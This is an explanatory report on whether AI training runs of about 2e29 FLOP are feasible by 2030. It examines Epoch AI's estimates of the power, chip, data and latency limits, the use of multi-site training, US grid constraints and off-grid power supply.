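Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. This stage usually follows the main training run, and in it a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. Distant sites can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model while they wait for the next update. The network between sites matters less as a developer uses more of its compute this way.

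### What companies have done

Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers but did not disclose how far apart they were. It also used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5. Epoch AI guessed that the Gemini 2.5 run used two to four neighboring buildings and between 20 and 200 MW.

Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta has run training jobs on 100,000 chips across several buildings since Llama 4, with high utilization. At Epoch's 1,700 watts per chip, that is about 170 MW. The buildings were close together, as 99% of messages between them arrived within 85 microseconds, enough time for light to travel only 17 km through fiber.

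The best evidence for long distances comes from a much smaller test. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, first in one data center in Chicago and then split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A round trip took 21 milliseconds. The split run kept more than 96% of the single-site speed, and utilization fell only from 51% to 49%. Each site added up its own gradients before sending anything, and the chips kept calculating during the exchange. NVIDIA sells the equipment and was promoting its training software. The test shows that 1,000 km need not slow training much, but a cluster this size needs only about 5 MW, so the result doesn't show that the method works with millions of chips.

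Li and colleagues found that keeping a copy of the model at each site can work badly for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so have much more gradient data to exchange for the same amount of calculation. With 128 experts and scarce bandwidth between two clusters, training was 49% faster when each cluster held different layers of the model than when each held a copy. Epoch's 72-trillion-parameter example is also a mixture-of-experts model and relies on copies, so it needs the full 6 petabits per second. Li and colleagues also observed that Meta's links between regions lost more than 20 times as many data packets as links within a building. Sites have to resend lost packets, which takes longer over a long link.

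Microsoft has linked sites about as far apart as those in NVIDIA's test, but at a far larger scale. In November 2025 it connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire put at roughly 700 miles apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager described "a network of sites supporting that one job." But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes using the network to allocate many kinds of work, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating training data. Two sites could share those tasks without exchanging gradients at every step.

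At least one frontier training run in 2026 seems to have used a single site. In March, OpenAI's chief executive said the company was training what he thought would be the best model in the world "on the first site in Abilene," according to *GPT 6*, a compilation on the website LifeArchitect. OpenAI uses both Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers to train frontier models, but it has not said that it used them together to train a single model. None of these cases involved a frontier model whose main training run spanned hundreds of kilometers.

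### Why companies still prefer one campus

Sevilla and Troynikov accept that a single campus is simpler. Each additional long link can fail and interrupt the run. Engineers have to coordinate scheduling, synchronization and saving progress across all the sites. The developer needs permits from many local governments, workers in many places and permission to lay fiber across state lines. A future training method might also need more communication than the links can carry, whereas a single campus can run any method that works on a distributed network. Transformer also described training across clusters as less efficient, although efficiency fell by less than 4% in NVIDIA's test.

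"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" argues that splitting a training run across several sites makes power easier to get. Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than it promised. If they supplied several smaller sites instead, they could more easily find new buyers for the power. Even the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the US carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so few places could supply a 10 GW campus from the grid. A network can also grow by adding sites wherever power becomes available.

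Sevilla and Troynikov expected companies to secure the largest single sites they could and to split a training run across sites only when they had to, most likely at scales above 10 GW. Meta may split its runs sooner. Li and colleagues write that Meta's next models will need millions of chips and that limits on power and the grid are forcing the company to spread them over several regions, some more than 200 km apart. They have already tested links of up to 500 km, using spools of fiber to simulate the distance.

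## Why power gave the lowest ceiling, and how firm 2e29 FLOP is

Epoch got its 2e29 FLOP figure from a simulation that combines the single-campus and multi-site power estimates. Epoch then compared this figure with separate estimates for chips, data and latency.

### How the model combines the limits

For power, the model calculates:

*power limit = larger of (single campus) and (smaller of network power and network bandwidth)*

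A training run across several sites needs both electricity and fast links, so the scarcer of the two limits its size. A developer can also use a single campus instead, so Epoch's model takes whichever option allows the larger run. Bandwidth is rarely the limit, because its range of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP is about ten times higher than the range for network power. The single-campus limit, 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, matters mainly if national power supply grows slowly. The combined range for power is 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, with 2e29 in the middle.

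Most inputs to the model are uncertain, so Epoch AI estimated a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for each one and fitted a metalog distribution, a flexible curve that can match all three. Epoch based the percentiles on evidence where it had some and otherwise on its "own guesses and intuitions." The 80% intervals therefore express Epoch's judgment rather than measured error rates.

Epoch also assumed that some inputs move together. For example, it gave growth in data-center power a correlation of 0.5 with growth in chip production, because investors who pay for one will probably pay for the other. It gave power growth the same correlation with the length of training runs, because developers will train for longer if power is scarce. But if runs get longer when power grows slowly, the correlation should be negative. The positive value in Epoch's table pairs long runs with plentiful power, which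 makes the range for the power ceiling wider than Epoch's reasoning implies.

### Four ranges that overlap

| Limit | 80% interval (FLOP) | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | Growth of US data-center capacity and one company's share of it |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | Usable text, images, video and audio |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | Delays as chips exchange results within each step |

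Epoch expected production of AI chips to grow 30% to 100% a year, limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor. In the median case, one developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training, enough for 9e29 FLOP. If the chips were four times as efficient as an H100, they would draw about 43 GW, more than five times the 8 GW that Epoch expected the best-supplied company to have for one run, so power would limit the run far more than chip supply would.

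Data is the most uncertain limit. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a run of only 8e28 FLOP. It thought images, video and audio might triple that supply. Because developers increase model size along with data, three times the data supports nine times the compute, or about 7e29 FLOP. If the other media add little, data could run short before power does. Epoch left out synthetic data (data generated by AI models), which might raise the limit much further.

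Latency is the only limit whose whole range lies above the range for power. The ranges for power, chips and data overlap, so power is the most likely to be the lowest limit, but this is not certain. As a rough check, if we treat each range as an independent bell curve on a logarithmic scale, power gives the lowest limit about 60% of the time, and chips and data about 20% each. Including Epoch's correlation between chip production and power growth would raise the share for power a little.

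The same check casts some doubt on Epoch's conclusion that 2e29 FLOP will "likely" be feasible. If 2e29 is the middle of the range for power, the chance that power will allow a run that large is only about even. The chance that there will also be enough chips and data is slightly less than a third. "Likely" is justified only if the power estimate is too cautious, and Epoch did describe it as conservative.

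If training compute keeps growing about 4x a year, it will also reach 2e29 FLOP by 2030, so the central estimate for power is only just enough for the trend to continue until then.

If the ceiling were off by a factor of ten, training compute would reach it only about 20 months earlier or later, because at 4x a year compute grows tenfold in log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.66 years. A developer that reached 2e29 FLOP at the end of 2030 would have passed 2e28 in spring 2029 and would reach 2e30 in late summer 2032. The 80% interval for power therefore covers a little over three years of growth.

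### Could power supply grow faster than the forecasts?

Epoch's most important assumption was that power for data centers would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. Those forecasts describe expected growth, which may be well below what the industry could build if customers paid for it.

Epoch's cost estimates suggest that AI companies could afford the power. An H100 chip cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts, including supporting equipment. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with carbon capture, so generating capacity for one chip costs $1,500 to $4,000. Epoch allowed about $2,000 more for the electricity each chip would use in a 270-day run, at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, twice what data centers were paying. At the high end, the total is $6,000, or 20% of the price of the chip.

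Epoch expected that by 2030 a dollar would buy eight times as much computing speed, and each unit of speed would need a quarter of the power. A dollar's worth of chips would then use twice as much power, raising the added cost to 40%. These are high estimates for a single run, because they include carbon capture and assign the whole cost of the plant to one set of chips. By the same method, a plant without carbon capture would add about 8% at 2024 prices and 17% in 2030.

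Money does less to shorten the wait for equipment and permits. When Epoch wrote, a new transmission line typically took about ten years, and a new power plant waited an average of five years in the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting to join the grid. Transformers could take two years to arrive. Gas plants also need pipelines, which the chief executive of NextEra saw as a possible obstacle. AI companies can't simply outbid other customers for existing power either, because state regulators oversee what utilities charge.

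Epoch also thought climate policy might limit the use of gas. The US government was aiming for carbon-free electricity by 2035, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon had pledged to become carbon neutral by 2030. So far these goals have not kept data centers from using more gas. Ostrovsky estimated that the nonrenewable share of their energy rose from roughly 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026.

Despite these obstacles, Epoch considered power "more malleable" than chip manufacturing. Many companies can build power plants, and the US added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. Most of that came quickly. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 220 GW was added from 2001 through 2005. Chip production, by contrast, is concentrated in a few companies, and their most advanced packaging lines are already used mostly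 for AI chips. New chip factories need large investments and highly specialized workers.

Epoch thought energy companies could add 100 GW if they planned three to five years ahead. A decision made at the end of 2026 would therefore bring new power between late 2029 and late 2031. Most of the power for a 2030 training run must therefore be on order already or ordered very soon.

### The dispute over the grid

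In early 2025, CSIS called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. CSIS was writing with funding from OpenAI, which stood to gain from policies that would speed up power supply. Data centers in Northern Virginia were waiting up to seven years for power, and the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already owned.

CSIS traced the shortage to a gap between rated capacity and firm capacity, the amount grid operators can count on when demand peaks. Since 2010 the rated capacity of American power plants had grown by 172 GW, but firm capacity had stayed flat or fallen as solar and wind replaced coal. PJM, the largest US grid operator, counted 84% of a coal plant's rated capacity as firm but only 13% of a solar plant's.

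In Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), Chris Gillett argued that America has enough electricity for its data centers but is slow to connect them and new power plants to the grid. The median power plant that came online in 2005 had waited less than 20 months for its connection, and by 2023 the wait was 55 months. Grid operators study connection requests in the order they arrive and may have to redo the studies for later requests when a developer withdraws. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000.

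The size of these queues is a poor guide to real demand. By October 2025, developers had requested 143.5 GW for data centers in Texas, well above the state grid's record demand of 85.9 GW, but some had requested connections for the same project in several places.

The most detailed recent forecast is by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry. They expect the US grid to gain only about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade, and other customers will need some of that. Data centers alone would add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. By 2027 the grid as a whole would have no firm capacity to spare after meeting peak demand and keeping the required reserve. PJM was already short, as its auction for 2027–28 secured 6.5 GW less than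 it needed.

Researchers at Epoch have been more optimistic. In a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Anson Ho and three colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that US power supply would "probably" keep up with data centers. He agreed that grid connections had been a bottleneck, but argued that companies able to pay for the chips could probably pay for power too. He also argued that generation had stayed flat in recent decades because demand had.

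Levitt and Giuffre of S&P Global expect data centers to need more power than the grid can generate and transmit, but they say the demand may still be met because some developers will find power elsewhere.

The SemiAnalysis forecast gives that position some support, despite its warnings about the grid. In 2024 Epoch assumed that US data-center capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW in six years, an average of about 8 GW a year. In the SemiAnalysis forecast, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect capacity to grow by more than twice that amount in 2026. They think the grid will fall far short and that companies will build most of the missing supply themselves. This supports Epoch's concern about grid connections, but it also suggests that utility forecasts don't limit how much power AI companies can get.

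### Gas turbines and off-grid power

Whether companies can build that much supply depends largely on gas equipment. CSIS reported that the main turbine manufacturers had orders stretching past 2028, so a new order was unlikely to produce power before 2030. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, by June 2026 turbines and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid took three to four years to arrive, compared with the usual wait of about 18 months. They expected the US to add less than 10 GW of rated gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, with faster growth from 2028.

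Data-center developers have partly avoided the turbine queue by buying other equipment, including fuel cells and large piston engines. These are faster to install than the big gas plants that utilities prefer, which take four to six years in some regions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that the turbine shortage had proved far easier to overcome than many feared. They expect off-grid power generated on site to supply well over half of new US data-center capacity from 2028.

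AI companies have also become less strict about reliability, which makes off-grid power cheaper. Data centers traditionally aimed to run 99.999% of the time, and a site without a grid connection needs a lot of spare equipment to achieve that. Many of Meta's AI data centers now have no backup generators and aim for 99%, which allows more than three days of downtime a year.

In a later article, SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of binding orders for equipment to power AI off the grid, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. That total is two and a half times the 30 GW that Epoch expected all American AI data centers to have in 2030. It overstates the power those data centers would get, because off-grid sites need more generating capacity than they use and some of the equipment may arrive late or go to other countries. SemiAnalysis also warned of substantial risk between an order and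 a working project. But if even half of the ordered capacity served American data centers by 2030, it would exceed Epoch's central estimate before counting any power from the grid.

### Whether chips, money or lead times will bind first

Epoch does not appear to have revised its ranking of the four limits since 2024. Its 2025 forecast with EPRI did not compare them again. Several of its later articles put more weight on other constraints, but many of those articles appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch newsletter that gives its authors' views and not necessarily the institute's.

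The case for chips is that computing capacity is growing more slowly than the 4x a year that training runs would need. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. This is within the 1.9x to 2.9x a year that Epoch assumed in 2024, based on 30% to 100% more chips and 44% more speed per chip each year. Total capacity has grown faster, about 3.3x a year since 2022 according to Luke Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but it can't grow faster than sales for long.

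If the world's computing capacity grew 2.5x a year and the largest training run grew 4x, the run's share of that capacity would have to rise more than sixfold in four years. Developers could limit that rise by training for longer or using lower-precision numbers, but they also need chips to serve users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing 3.4x a year while use is growing about 10x, though it describes the demand figures as very uncertain.

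A shortage of computing capacity doesn't show which input is scarce. In March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* suggested that such limits could reflect a combined shortage of chips, power and data centers.

In September 2025, Epoch AI published an argument that investors' caution and longer construction times would slow growth before any physical limit stopped it. Investors want to see returns from one round of spending before they pay for a much larger one, and each round takes longer to build:

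| Project | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Buying chips | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Every tenfold increase in computing capacity would add about a year to the wait. If OpenAI's capacity kept growing at its recent rate, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the delays would push that to about 2035. The argument applies to a company's total capacity, so a developer could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by using more of its chips for training. The table also supports Epoch's view that power is more malleable than chips, since a new chip factory takes about twice as long to build as a large power plant.

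A 2e29 FLOP training run now looks affordable for the industry as a whole, although a single company would have to pay for it. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the chips would cost about $200 billion for a three-month run or $100 billion for a six-month run. It has since put AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year, so the larger sum is about a fifth of annual spending.

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that funding can't sustain the current pace of growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that, he expects it to take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth.
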